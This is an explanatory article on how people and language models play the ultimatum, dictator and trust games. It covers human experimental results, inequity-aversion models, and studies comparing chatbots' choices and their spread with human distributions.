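# Ultimatum, dictator and trust games played by language models and by people

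## What are the three games, and how do people play them?

The ultimatum, dictator and trust games are short experiments in which two people, usually anonymous strangers, divide a sum of money. Economists use them to measure fairness, altruism, reciprocity and trust. The games suit this purpose because a player who cared only about money would have one obvious course of action in each. When people act differently, the usual explanation is that they have social preferences, meaning that they care about what others receive, or about how others behave, as well as about their own payoff.

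Since 2023, researchers have had large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, play the same games and have compared their answers with people's. Many of the models' answers look fair or even generous. These choices may show something like concern for the other player, or the models may be reproducing answers that they learned from human text or that their training rewarded. To judge between these explanations, readers need to know how the games work, what people do in them, and how economists infer motives from choices.

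### The rules, and what a selfish player would do

The dictator game is the simplest. One player, the dictator, has $10 and decides how much to pass to a second player, the recipient, who has no say. The dictator keeps the rest and the game ends, so a purely selfish dictator passes nothing.

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a split of the $10, and a responder accepts or rejects it. If the responder accepts an offer of $3, the proposer keeps $7; if the responder rejects it, both get nothing. Economists work out what selfish players would do by starting from the last move and working back, a method called backward induction. The responder moves last and gets nothing by rejecting, so a selfish responder accepts any positive amount, even one cent. A selfish proposer foresees this and offers one cent. Some experimenters ask responders to state in advance the smallest share they would accept,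 called their minimum acceptable offer. This shows how a responder would answer every possible offer, while an ordinary round shows only the response to the offer made.

In the trust game, also known as the investment game, the players can increase the total amount of money. Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe introduced it in 1995. An investor and a trustee each start with $10. The investor sends any part of the $10 to the trustee, and the experimenter triples it. The trustee then returns as much or as little as they like. For example, if the investor sends $5, the trustee receives $15 and has $25 in total. If the trustee then returns $7, the investor ends with $12 and the trustee with $18. Backward induction predicts that a selfish trustee will return nothing, so a selfish investor who expects this will send nothing. Both then end with $10, although a full transfer would have given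 them $40 to share.

### How people play

Most dictators give something, but the amount varies widely. In the best-known early experiment, Forsythe, Horowitz and colleagues (1994) ran the dictator and ultimatum games side by side (*Fairness in simple bargaining experiments*). *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (Fehr and Schmidt, 1999) reports that about 20% of the dictators gave nothing, about 60% gave something but less than half, and about 20% gave exactly half. In a 1995 study by James Andreoni and John Miller, roughly 40% gave nothing, 20% gave less than half, and 40% gave half. Dictators almost never gave more than half.

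Engel (2011), in *Dictator games*, pooled about 25 years of such experiments and found a mean gift of about 28%, or $2.80 out of $10. That mean combines people who keep everything, people who split evenly and people who give something in between, so a player who gave exactly $2.80 every time would match it but would not resemble any human population. Giving falls by about half when experimenters use double-blind procedures, so that even they can't tell who gave what. Zhang and Ortmann re-analysed Engel's data in 2014 and found the results robust with one important exception: giving drops when dictators may also take money from the recipient.

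Ultimatum offers are higher and vary less than dictator offers. Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze ran the first ultimatum experiment in Germany in 1982, with sums of 4 to 10 marks. Proposers offered 36.7% on average, and one responder rejected an offer of 1.20 marks out of 4, or 30%. *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) combines 75 results from 37 papers and reports a mean offer of 40.4%, with responders rejecting 16.2% of offers. In industrialised societies the average offer is usually between 40 and 50%. Across the experiments that Fehr and Schmidt tabulate, 71% of individual offers were also in that range and under 4% were below 20%. Hyper-fair offers, which give the responder more than half, were almost absent.

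Low offers are rare because the lower an offer is, the more often responders refuse it. *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) summarizes the human literature, noting that responders often reject offers below 20%. A responder who refuses $2 out of $10 gives up $2 to deprive the proposer of $8. No selfish player would do this in a single anonymous round, since there is no later round in which a reputation for toughness could help.

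In the trust game, both investors and trustees depart from the selfish benchmark. EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, a teaching summary from Georgia State University, describes the 1995 experiment, in which 32 pairs played once under double-blind conditions. Thirty of the 32 investors sent money, averaging $5.16. The amounts ranged from $1 to $10, with five investors sending all $10, six sending $5, four sending $3 and two sending $1. Trustees were more sharply divided. Of the 28 who had been sent more than $1, twelve returned $1 or nothing, while about four in ten returned more than the investor had sent. On average, investors ended up about 50 cents worse off than if they had kept their money.

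The same researchers then showed a new group a report of what the first 32 pairs had done. Investors sent an average of $5.36, hardly more than before, but trustees returned an average of $6.46, so trusting was now profitable. The difference in returns was significant only at the 10% level, though the amounts investors sent and trustees returned were more closely linked than in the first group. This result is relevant to studying players that have read about the game beforehand.

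Later studies have found broadly the same pattern. Investors typically send about half of what they have, and trustees return a little more than a third of the tripled sum. The investor needs a third back to break even, so the typical investment makes roughly zero profit. *Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011) collected 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants and found that the amount sent depends on whether the experimenters pay everyone or pay at random, and on whether the investor faces a real or a simulated partner. It also found that the share trustees return depends on the multiplier.

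### Cultures and stakes

People vary in how they play all three games. Among the ultimatum studies that Oosterbeek and colleagues review, mean offers range from 26%, among 21 participants in Peru who each had $160 to divide, to 51%, among 11 participants in Japan. Both samples are small, and comparisons between countries do not always agree. A 1991 experiment in four countries found higher offers in the United States than in Japan, while a 1999 experiment found the reverse. Such studies typically draw their players from only one city in each country, so they cannot show whether players in Pittsburgh differ more from players in Tokyo than from players in New York. When Oosterbeek and colleagues pooled the data by region, they found differences in how responders behaved but not in how proposers did. Standard measures of national culture explained almost none of the difference.

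The evidence on how dictator game giving varies between societies is mixed. *Social preferences across different populations*, a meta-analysis of dictator and ultimatum games, describes research in which people in societies with more market trade make higher offers in both. It contrasts this with Engel's finding that dictators in less developed countries give more. The two results are hard to reconcile because development and market trade usually go together.

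Larger sums change behaviour less than one might expect. Fehr and Schmidt cite an Indonesian experiment by Lisa Cameron in which 57% of offers were between 40 and 50% of a prize worth three months of the participants' income, against 66% when the prize was a fifth as large. Across all the studies in the meta-analysis by Oosterbeek and colleagues, going from the smallest prize to the largest lowers the offered share by less than six percentage points. Larger stakes affect rejections more. In the widest test, Steffen Andersen and colleagues (2011) had 916 people in villages in Northeast India play for sums from 20 to 20,000 rupees, roughly 1.6 to 1,600 hours of local wages. As the stakes rose, proposers offered smaller shares and responders grew less willing to reject them. Polachek and colleagues point out that Andersen's team worded the instructions to draw out low offers because they wanted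 to see how responders would treat them. The offers are therefore a poor guide to what villagers would have proposed under neutral wording.

Forsythe and colleagues ran the ultimatum and dictator games with and without real payment. Doubling the sum made no difference to their results, but they could reproduce the ultimatum results only when players were paid. Oosterbeek and colleagues left studies with hypothetical money out of their meta-analysis to keep the results comparable.

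### What a difference between two games can show

In the ultimatum game, a proposer who offers $4 out of $10 may want the responder to have $4, or may only fear that the responder will refuse $1. The dictator game removes that fear because the recipient cannot refuse. The amount people give as dictators is therefore an estimate of how much they give for its own sake, and the extra amount the same people offer as proposers is an estimate of how much they add to avoid a refusal.

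Forsythe and colleagues designed their experiment to compare the ultimatum and dictator games. Their paid players made significantly different choices in the two games, so they concluded that fairness by itself cannot explain ultimatum offers. The pooled averages are consistent with this. People give about $4.00 in the ultimatum game and about $2.80 in the dictator game, and the $1.20 difference looks like strategy. This estimate is rough because the two averages come from different people in different countries, and a fair comparison has to be made within one experiment. When Gary Charness and Uri Gneezy (2008) told players the other person's family name, dictator gifts rose from about 18% to 27% of the sum, while ultimatum offers did not change. The possibility of refusal seems to crowd out other considerations.

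Sending money in the trust game is similarly ambiguous. *Reciprocal Motives*, an experimental paper on the game, observes that investors may send money because they expect some of it back, or because they want the trustee to have it. The right comparison is a dictator game with the same tripling, in which the second player cannot return anything. Suppose that investors send $5 on average in the trust game and $3 in the matching dictator game. The $3 reflects generosity, perhaps increased by the tripling, and the remaining $2 reflects trust. An ordinary dictator game would not be a suitable comparison, because the recipient gets only one dollar for each dollar given.

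James Cox extended this idea in 2004 with a third game to test the trustee's motives, in which the second player receives the money automatically rather than by the first player's choice. If trustees return more after a deliberate transfer than after an automatic one of the same size, the difference measures reciprocity, the wish to repay a kindness; otherwise they are just sharing what they have. Mayo, McCabe and Krueger (2020), in *Studying the Robustness of the Triadic Trust Design with Mechanical Turk Subjects*, repeated the design with online workers and again found trust among investors but not reciprocity among trustees. Drucker, Horn and colleagues (2026), in *How to Identify Trust and Reciprocity*, likewise found that people who received money automatically did not return significantly less than people whose partners had chosen to send it. The design can separate the two motives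 in principle, but much of what looks like repayment in the ordinary trust game may be sharing.

Ashraf et al. (2006) note in *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness* that investors in the trust game lose money on average, and that many experiments have found the same. Investors must therefore either expect too much back from their partners or get something other than money out of sending it.

### A formula for envy and guilt

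Fehr and Schmidt proposed a way to describe fairness with two numbers per person. They assume that some people dislike unequal outcomes, whether they have less than the other player or more, and that most dislike having less more strongly. (Their own term is inequity aversion; this attitude also goes by the name of inequality aversion.) For two players, one with a payoff of x and the other with y, the first player's utility is

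U = x − α · max(y − x, 0) − β · max(x − y, 0)

The first term is the player's own money. The second subtracts a penalty when the other player has more, and its weight α (alpha) is commonly read as envy. The third subtracts a penalty when the other player has less, and its weight β (beta) is commonly read as guilt. Only one penalty can apply at a time. Fehr and Schmidt require β to be at least 0, less than 1, and no larger than α. They rule out a β of 1 because they find it implausible that a person would throw away a dollar just to reduce their lead. They set no upper limit on α. For a purely selfish player, both weights are zero.

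Take a responder with an offer of s dollars out of 10, where s is less than 5. Accepting leaves the responder with s and the proposer with 10 − s, a gap of 10 − 2s in the proposer's favour. The utility of accepting is therefore s − α(10 − 2s). Rejecting leaves both with nothing, no gap, and a utility of zero. The responder accepts when the first number is at least as large as the second, which rearranges to

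s ≥ 10α / (1 + 2α)

When α is 0, the responder accepts any offer. The minimum acceptable offer is $2.50 when α is 0.5, $3.33 when α is 1, and $4.44 when α is 4. It stays below $5 however large α becomes, so nobody in this theory refuses an even split. For example, when α is 1, an offer of $3 leaves a gap of $4 and a utility of 3 − 4 = −1, which is less than the zero from refusing, while an offer of $4 leaves a gap of $2 and a utility of 4 − 2 = 2.

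A dictator who gives g dollars, up to half of the $10, keeps 10 − g and is ahead by 10 − 2g, so the utility is 10 − g − β(10 − 2g). Each extra dollar given costs the dictator one dollar and narrows the gap by two, which changes utility by 2β − 1. The dictator therefore gives half if β exceeds 0.5, gives nothing if β is below 0.5, and is indifferent between all gifts up to $5 if β is exactly 0.5. A dictator who gave more than $5 would lose more money and also suffer envy from being behind, so the theory predicts no hyper-fair gifts at any permitted values of α and β.

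Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge that the all-or-nothing prediction is wrong for people, since most dictators in the 1994 experiment gave something between nothing and half. They suggest fixing this by letting guilt grow more than proportionally with the gap. The first dollars given then relieve more guilt than later ones, so a dictator may stop partway. They kept the linear version because it is simpler.

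The formula also shows how closely a selfish proposer might imitate a fair one. Based on past ultimatum game results, Fehr and Schmidt assume that 30% of responders have an α of 0, 30% have 0.5, 30% have 1 and 10% have 4. A proposer who cares only about money, and who knows these proportions but not the particular responder's α, faces the following choice when dividing $10.

| Offer | Responders who accept | Proposer's share if accepted | Proposer's average earnings |
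|---|---|---|---|
| $0.01 | 30% | $9.99 | $3.00 |
| $2.50 | 60% | $7.50 | $4.50 |
| $3.33 | 90% | $6.67 | $6.00 |
| $4.44 | 100% | $5.56 | $5.56 |
| $5.00 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 |

A proposer with no interest in fairness does best by offering a third of the sum, so an ultimatum offer of $3.33 out of $10 is not evidence of kindness on its own. An equal split earns this proposer only a dollar less on average.

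The same arithmetic fits the trust game rather well. A trustee whose β exceeds 0.5 returns enough to make the two players equal, and one whose β is lower returns nothing. If the investor sends $5, the investor has $5 left and the trustee has $25. A trustee with the higher β then returns $10, so both finish with $15. The investor gains $5 if the trustee returns money and loses $5 otherwise, so sending money pays only if more than half of trustees have a β above 0.5. Fehr and Schmidt put the proportion at 40%, which implies an average loss of $1 on a $5 investment. Berg's investors sent about $5 and lost 50 cents on average.

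Fehr and Schmidt chose these proportions to fit the ultimatum data and did not estimate them formally, which Ken Binmore and Avner Shaked criticised in 2010. Later estimates have been mixed, and some have found β larger than α, contradicting the theory's central assumption. The formula also depends only on the final payoffs and has no term for intentions, so a mean offer and an unlucky one count the same. It is still useful for measurement because it turns a set of choices into two numbers that researchers can compare between players, whether or not envy and guilt produced the choices.

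### How a language model is trained

A language model can play these games because it can read the rules as text and write an answer. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes how probable each possible next token is. Developers first train it on an enormous quantity of text, most of it by human writers, and adjust its internal numbers so that the token that actually came next becomes more probable. This produces a base model, which continues text and has no fixed role. Given the instructions for a dictator game, it might continue with a participant's answer, more instructions, or a textbook paragraph on what participants usually do. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant or a reasoning model. Developers typically train it further on examples of good answers, have people rate competing answers, and adjust the model so that highly rated kinds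 of answer become more probable. For reasoning models, they also reward correct solutions to problems, such as those in mathematics, that the model reaches by writing out intermediate steps. When the finished model answers, a program draws one token after another according to their probabilities. Polachek and colleagues explain that a low setting of a parameter called temperature concentrates the draw on the most probable tokens, and a higher setting lets less probable ones through. The same model can therefore offer $5 on one run and $4 on the next, so researchers usually put the same question to it many times.

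## How is a chatbot compared with people, and what counts as a match?

A researcher has a chatbot play the dictator game by sending it the rules as text and reading a number from its reply. Mei, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *A Turing test of whether AI chatbots are behaviorally similar to humans*, set the pattern that many later studies follow. Their prompt tells the model that it has $100 to divide with a partner, who simply receives the amount the model chooses, and asks for one concrete choice in square brackets. A program extracted the number and the researchers checked it by hand. They left the system prompt, a separate text that sets the model's general role, at the usual "You are a helpful assistant."

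Each answer came from a fresh session, so the model had no record of its earlier choices. Mei and colleagues ran 30 sessions for each role at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. They discarded replies with no usable choice, which made up about 1% of GPT-4's replies in the three games and 13% of GPT-3.5's. Nobody paid the models, so the researchers could only ask how they would play.

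*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 12 published experiments with language models. Three used a temperature of 0, five used 1, and one used 0.7. Only four reported how many answers they had discarded. Temperature seems to matter little, but the form of the answer matters more. When Wang and colleagues replaced a free choice of number with a menu of 21 amounts, the average choice changed significantly in 11 of 20 combinations of model and role. Telling the model to answer as a certain kind of person changed the average choice in about 36% of their tests, and more often when the persona was an occupation. They recommend using the default temperature, no persona and an open answer, and reporting the number of unusable replies.

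Asking one model 30 times is also more like asking one person 30 times, and wiping their memory after each answer, than like asking 30 people. Human experiments mostly take one answer from each person, so their spread shows how people differ from one another, while the model's spread shows how much one player's answers vary. Mei and colleagues suggest that a chatbot may vary about as much as one person would if asked repeatedly. Their human data cannot test this, but the point is fair if the aim is to find out whether a model resembles *a* person. It does not justify a narrow range of answers when a researcher uses the model to stand in for a population. Mei and colleagues also worry about the narrow range, because a single chatbot deals with huge numbers of people.

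### What GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chose

The human data come from MobLab, a platform that teachers use to run economics experiments in class. They cover 88,595 players in 59 countries between 2015 and 2023, most of them college and high-school students. The models were the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Every game began with $100, which in the trust game went to the investor alone. The table shows the trustee's choice after an investment of $50, which the experimenter tripled to $150. The trust-game averages for people and GPT-4 follow from the payoffs that Mei and colleagues report.

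| Role and choice | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator: gift out of $100 | $25.70 on average | $35.20 on average, most often $30 | $50 every time |
| Proposer: offer out of $100 | Most often $50 | $45.20 on average, most often $40 | $50 every time |
| Responder: minimum acceptable offer | Most often near $50 | $32.50 on average, most often $30 | Most often $1, with a second peak at $50 |
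| Investor: amount sent out of $100 | $43.70 on average | $36.30 on average, most often $30 | $46.10 on average, most often $50 |
| Trustee: amount returned out of $150 | $59.20 on average | $112.50 on average, most often $100 | $89.20 on average, most often $100 |

Both models gave more than people as dictators and returned more as trustees. GPT-3.5 offered about $10 more when the other player could refuse, as people tend to. GPT-4 split the money equally whether or not refusal was possible. Human responders would have accepted about 92% of its equal offers, which would have earned it $46 on average. Human proposers would have earned $33.50 from the same responders, who would have refused almost a third of their offers.

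GPT-4's play as a responder fits badly with its play as a dictator. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, a dictator who gives half must have a β (guilt) of at least 0.5, and the theory requires α (envy) to be at least as large as β. As a responder, a player with those weights would refuse any offer below $25 out of $100, but GPT-4 was most often willing to take $1. No pair of weights that the theory permits produces both choices, although each looks reasonable by itself, since an even split is the textbook fair choice and accepting $1 is the textbook rational one. The model's wording also differed between the roles, with "fair" and "equal" standing out in the dictator game and "better than" and "nothing" when it accepted $1.

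These choices, including GPT-3.5's gifts as a dictator, changed with the set-up. GPT-4 accepted $1 in most sessions when the system prompt made it a mathematician, but usually demanded $50 when it was a legislator. Its median demand as a responder fell to $15 after it had played the proposer in the same session, and both models sent more as investors after playing the trustee. How a model was accessed also made a difference. The paid web version of ChatGPT in February 2023 mostly resembled GPT-4, but as an investor it sent only $19.60 on average.

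### A Turing test for choices

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge converses with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Mei and colleagues adapted the test to compare choices in games instead of conversation. They drew one of the model's choices and one human choice at random and looked up how common each was among people. The more common choice won because it was considered more typically human. If the two were equally common, usually because they were the same amount, the result was a tie. They repeated the draw 10,000 times for each role.

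Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation*, give an exact formula for the win rate that makes the random draws unnecessary. If pₖ is the share of people who choose option k, and qₖ is the share of the model's answers on that option, then

W = Σₖ Σₗ qₖ pₗ · 1[pₖ > pₗ]

The last factor is 1 when more people choose k than l, and 0 otherwise. The sum is therefore the total probability of all pairings in which the model's choice is the more common one.

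By this measure, a model that always gives the same answer can score as more human than one that copies the human population perfectly. Suppose that, out of $100, 40% of people give half, 35% give nothing and 25% give $30. A model that always gives half ties with the 40% of people who also give half and wins against the other 60%, who make rarer choices. A model that makes each choice as often as people do matches the person it is compared with 0.40² + 0.35² + 0.25² = 34.5% of the time. The remaining comparisons divide equally, so it wins about 33% and loses about 33%.

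As an ultimatum proposer, GPT-4 always offered $50, the most common human offer, so it won 66% of comparisons, tied 34% and lost none. Across eight roles, including some in games about risk and cooperation, GPT-4 won 45%, tied 24% and lost 31%, while GPT-3.5 won 30% and lost 45%. When one human was compared with another, each won about 40% of the time. Mei and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 passes the test and GPT-3.5 fails it.

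Matching the human average also has little to do with how well a chatbot does on the test. GPT-4 gave almost twice the human average as a dictator, yet it won 46% of comparisons and lost 34%. As an investor, it sent within $3 of the human average but lost 65% of comparisons. Human investors often choose extremes, and a large group sends everything, so the middle amount that GPT-4 usually sent was close to the human average but fairly rare among humans.

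All this assumes a judge who knows how people choose but not how the model does. Mei and colleagues point out in a footnote that a judge who knew both would reach the opposite verdict on a model that always makes the most common choice. Such a judge would know that any other choice must have come from a person, so the model would lose every comparison in which the two choices differed. Even a judge who knew nothing about the model would grow suspicious after seeing it make the same choice many times. In the example above, the chance that 30 people drawn at random would all give half is about one in a trillion, though one consistent person asked 30 times might well do so.

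### Matching the average and matching the spread

A stricter standard requires the model's average to be close to the human one. Finding no significant difference isn't enough, because a small or noisy sample can hide a real one. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) used equivalence tests, which require positive evidence of closeness. It compared models with pooled human figures of 40% for ultimatum offers and 28% for dictator gifts, using a margin of five percentage points either way that was fixed in advance. A model passed only if the whole 90% confidence interval for its difference from the human figure lay within that margin.

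Bin Tareaf tested 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, all small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card. Only Qwen2.5-14B matched human ultimatum offers. The other models' average offers ranged from 20% to 60% of the sum. None of the 12 matched human dictator gifts. Bin Tareaf notes that matching an average is weaker evidence than matching individual decisions. Qwen2.5-14B illustrates this, because its average offer was 40% in run after run. The human averages also come mostly from students in rich countries, so a model that doesn't match them may still resemble another group of people.

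Researchers often compare whole distributions using the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average change in choices that would turn one distribution into the other. In the earlier example, turning the human population into one that always gives half means moving 35% of people by $50 and 25% by $20, an average of 0.35 × 50 + 0.25 × 20 = $22.50 per person. The model that copies the population has a distance of zero, so the two measures rank the models in opposite orders.

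The two measures also rank real models differently. *How Different AI Chatbots Behave?* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to five companies' models as of July 2024, with 50 answers for each game. It used the original study's prompts and human data, and the two papers share several authors. Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model at the time, had the highest win rate, at 46.4%. No model came near the human distribution by Wasserstein distance. The closest was a 2023 version of GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model whose choices were fairly diverse. Larger models in the Llama 3 and Claude 3 families varied less than smaller ones, and a later version of GPT-4 mostly varied less than an earlier one.

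The models also differed a good deal from one another. Most gave half as dictators, but in the ultimatum game Gemini 1.5 Pro often made hyper-fair offers of $90 to $99. Llama 3.1 405B usually demanded an equal split as a responder. The models were more alike as investors, sending about half. Xie and colleagues computed how far each player's apparent preferences shifted from game to game. They found Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet less consistent than the whole human population, which mixes thousands of different people. Mistral Large 2 was slightly more consistent than that population.

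Wang and colleagues ran the same dictator and ultimatum games 100 times each, along with two games about risk and public goods. To compare the spread of answers, they divided each standard deviation by the range of possible choices and averaged the results over five roles. The average was 0.231 for people, 0.054 for GPT-4o (November 2024 version), 0.030 for DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025 version) and 0.110 for the small Qwen2.5-7B. Llama 3.1 8B came close to the human figure, at 0.218. Yet GPT-4o passed the Turing test in every game, while Llama failed it in two, more than any other model. A model's answers can be as spread out as people's but fall in different places, and a wider spread does not in itself improve a model's result on the test. GPT-4o accepted $1 as a responder in all 100 sessions. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025), a review of the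 wider field, likewise describes models' choices in such games as less varied than people's.

Newer models still differ from people. Saxena and colleagues tested eight language models, among them GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Haiku 5.5, on seven roles from the original study, four of them in the ultimatum and trust games and one in the dictator game. They sorted the answers into ten equal bins. Several models had higher win rates than people, but averaged over the seven roles, each of them was further from the human distribution than a program that spread its choices evenly over the bins would have been. GPT-6 Sol's win rate was about 27 percentage points above that of the even spread, and its distance from the human distribution was greater by about 16% of the range.

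The same experiment included decision models, a recent type of AI model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing a reply. The four strongest were closer to the spread of human choices than the language models in 79 of 80 comparisons, but had lower win rates than all the language models. So whether a model "matches" people in these games can depend on which of the two measures a researcher reports.

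### How much weight on the other player's money?

Mei and colleagues also tried to describe all of a player's choices with one number. They assumed that a player maximises

U = b × own payoff + (1 − b) × partner's payoff

A selfish player has a b of 1, a wholly selfless one has a b of 0, and one with a b of 0.5 counts both payoffs equally and so maximises the total. For a range of values of b, the researchers calculated the highest utility a player could expect against human partners and the fraction by which the actual choices fell short of it. They squared the shortfalls, averaged them over all the games, and chose the value of b with the smallest average error. The best-fitting value was 0.5 for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and 0.6 for people. Xie and colleagues later also found 0.5 for all five of the leading models they tested.

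The difference is smaller than it sounds. To two decimal places, GPT-4's average error is 0.03 whether b is 0.5 or 0.6. For people it is 0.05 at the lower value and 0.04 at the higher. Some games also favour 0.5 whatever the player does. A dictator who gives g dollars out of 100 keeps 100 − g, so with equal weights

U = 0.5 × (100 − g) + 0.5 × g = 50

With equal weights, g cancels out of the formula, so a dictator is indifferent between all splits. Any choice therefore fits the formula perfectly, whether the dictator keeps everything, gives everything away or picks at random. The same is true of a trustee, who also divides a fixed sum. The formula does make a definite prediction for the investor. Each dollar sent becomes three, so a player who wanted the largest total would send all $100, but GPT-4 typically sent half.

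With a b of 0.6, the linear formula is no better at describing people, since it predicts that every dictator keeps everything. Mei and colleagues therefore tried a second version that uses square roots:

U = (b × √own payoff + (1 − b) × √partner's payoff)²

A square root rises steeply at first and then flattens, so the first dollars to reach either player count for more than later ones. The dictator now has a single best gift, at the point where one more dollar adds as much to the partner's term as it takes from the dictator's own:

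b / √(100 − g) = (1 − b) / √g

which rearranges to

g = 100 × (1 − b)² / (b² + (1 − b)²)

A weight of 0.5 gives an equal split. A weight of 0.6 gives 100 × 0.16 / 0.52, or about $31, not far from the average gift of 28% in Engel's pooled experiments. When Mei and colleagues fitted this version to the dictator game alone, allowing for some randomness in the choices, they estimated weights of 0.66 for people, 0.58 for GPT-3.5 and 0.50 for GPT-4, which imply gifts of about $21, $34 and $50. The actual averages were $25.70, $35.20 and $50, so the formula summarizes them fairly well. However, it gives each population a single best gift, although human dictators give different amounts.

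The result was quite different for the ultimatum game alone, where a b of 1, meaning pure selfishness, fitted best for people and for both models. This is easy to understand for proposers. Low offers risk refusal, so GPT-4's equal splits were almost perfect choices even for a selfish player. They were also almost perfect for a player with a b of 0.6, so its offers cannot be used to tell which of the two values is right.

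The result for responders comes from a gap in the formula. Refusing $10 out of $100 costs the responder $10 and the proposer $90. Since neither weight can be negative, neither loss can count in favour of refusal, and acceptance always scores higher. Refusal scores least badly when b equals 1, which gives the proposer's loss no weight. The formula therefore classifies a responder who refuses out of anger at an unfair offer as selfish, although a selfish responder would never refuse. Fehr and Schmidt's envy term can describe such a person. Mei and colleagues say only that the models act *as if* they were maximising an average of the two payoffs, and the figure of 0.5 should be read the same way.

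### An account of why models and people differ

Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, offers a general explanation for the differences. He lists fifteen earlier studies and finds that models are usually fairer than people, more cooperative, or closer to what game theory predicts for rational players. He then divides a human choice into two parts:

human choice = classical baseline + δ

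The baseline is what a fully rational player would do. The remainder, δ (delta), arises because people cannot work everything out, so they fall back on habits, comparisons and rules of thumb. A language model has been trained on textbooks that already give the answer. Teo argues that in a well-known game the model retrieves the baseline from this material without the limited reasoning that produces δ in people, so its own δ should be about zero.

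Some models fit the theoretical solution to the ultimatum game when they play the responder. GPT-4o's minimum of $1 is the textbook answer, while most people demand more. One study also found that models with greater reasoning ability came closer to the theoretical solution.

The dictator game is a serious problem for Teo's account. Its baseline is zero, so people's average gift of 28% gives them a δ of 28 percentage points, and a model that retrieved the baseline would keep everything. GPT-4 gave 50%, nearly twice as far from the baseline as people are. The baseline for trustees in the trust game is also zero, but people returned about $59 out of $150 and GPT-3.5 returned $112.50. Teo himself lists models as fairer than people in the dictator game. He could reply that human writing is full of advice to split things equally and that models retrieve this instead. That would keep the idea of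 retrieval but give up the claim that models retrieve the classical baseline, and the theory would then need a way to predict which text a model will draw on.

Teo proposes several experiments but reports no new ones. One would describe the same game in at least five wordings. He expects people's choices to stay stable and a model's retrieved answers to change. The effect of the answer menu in Wang and colleagues' tests is compatible with this, although a menu changes more than the wording. Another experiment would use games so new that no training text contains a solution. A model would have to work out its own answer, and Teo expects its errors to follow patterns in its training data that differ from the patterns in human errors.

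He also predicts that people depart from the baseline by at least half a standard deviation more when they face a particular person than when they see only the combined behaviour of a group. Charness and Gneezy's experiment with family names fits this prediction for dictators but not for ultimatum proposers.

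## How much do models give when the other player has no say?

Most language models give half in the dictator game, as GPT-4 did every time when Mei and colleagues tested it in March 2023. But some models give nothing, and some often give away most of the money. A small change in wording can also shift the same model from one of these answers to another.

### Eight models, ten wordings

In *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025), Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues tested how much a model's gift depends on details that should not matter. They wrote ten neutral versions of the instructions by hand and ran each version ten times on each of eight models, at a temperature of 1. The models, released between late 2023 and spring 2025, were Mixtral 8x7B, Claude 3 Haiku, Llama 3 70B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4.1 mini and Grok 3 mini.

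In the standard set-up, the model was given the usual helpful-assistant system prompt and asked to divide $10 with another participant. The researchers then changed one thing at a time, trying eight system prompts, eight amounts and eight units. One system prompt was empty, three were very short, and four were long prompts from real chat products (DeepSeek, Claude, Grok and Gemini). Some amounts had 10 or 20 decimal places, and the units included currencies, litres of water and kilograms of rice.

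Most models centred on an equal split in every condition, and Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3 hardly departed from it. Qwen 2.5 7B was the most likely to keep more than half. When the other models departed from an equal split, they tended to give more than half, and Grok, Gemini and Llama did so frequently. Gifts of more than half are uncommon among people. In Engel's pooled experiments, about 5% of human dictators gave everything.

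The short system prompts made little difference except to Mixtral. DeepSeek's long prompt made DeepSeek, Gemini, GPT-4.1 mini and Llama markedly more generous, and Grok's had a similar effect on the last three, while Claude's changed little. (Einwiller and colleagues are not quite consistent here, since they also describe DeepSeek-V3 as barely moving from half in any condition.)

Gemini 2.0 Flash was the most erratic. It gave a larger share as the amount to be split grew, whereas people tend to give a smaller one. It was also far more generous when the prompt used "BTC" than when it used "Bitcoin". Both names refer to the same currency, so a preference about who receives what can't explain the difference.

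Scoring errors could account for some of the largest gifts. Each model answered freely, then converted its own answer into an amount kept and an amount given. If it swapped the two amounts, a gift of $3 would be recorded as $7. No second judge checked the conversion.

### What an equal split can establish

If a model gives half in all 100 sessions and Fehr and Schmidt's formula describes it, its β (the weight on guilt) is at least 0.5. A β of 0.6 and a β of 0.9 both fit these answers. The answers also don't measure α, the weight on envy, because a dictator who gives half never has less than the other player. Repeating the game another thousand times would not narrow down either value. A program that always answers "half" would produce the same 100 answers without valuing either player's money.

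Changing the price of giving would separate these possibilities, because players who look alike in the ordinary game would then make different choices. Suppose the experimenter triples whatever the dictator gives. A dictator who gives g dollars out of 10 keeps 10 − g, and the recipient gets 3g. If the dictator gives $2.50, both end up with $7.50.

| Player | Gift in the ordinary game | Gift when the experimenter triples it |
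|---|---|---|
| Selfish | $0 | $0 |
| Inequality-averse, with β above 0.5 | $5 | $2.50 |
| Follows the rule "answer half" | $5 | $5 |
| Wants the largest total | Any amount | $10 |

Making gifts more expensive would also narrow down β. If the recipient gets only 50 cents for each dollar given, each dollar reduces the gap between the players by $1.50, so giving is worthwhile only when β is above two thirds. A dictator with a β of 0.6 would give nothing, while one with 0.7 would give $6.67 and leave both players with $3.33.

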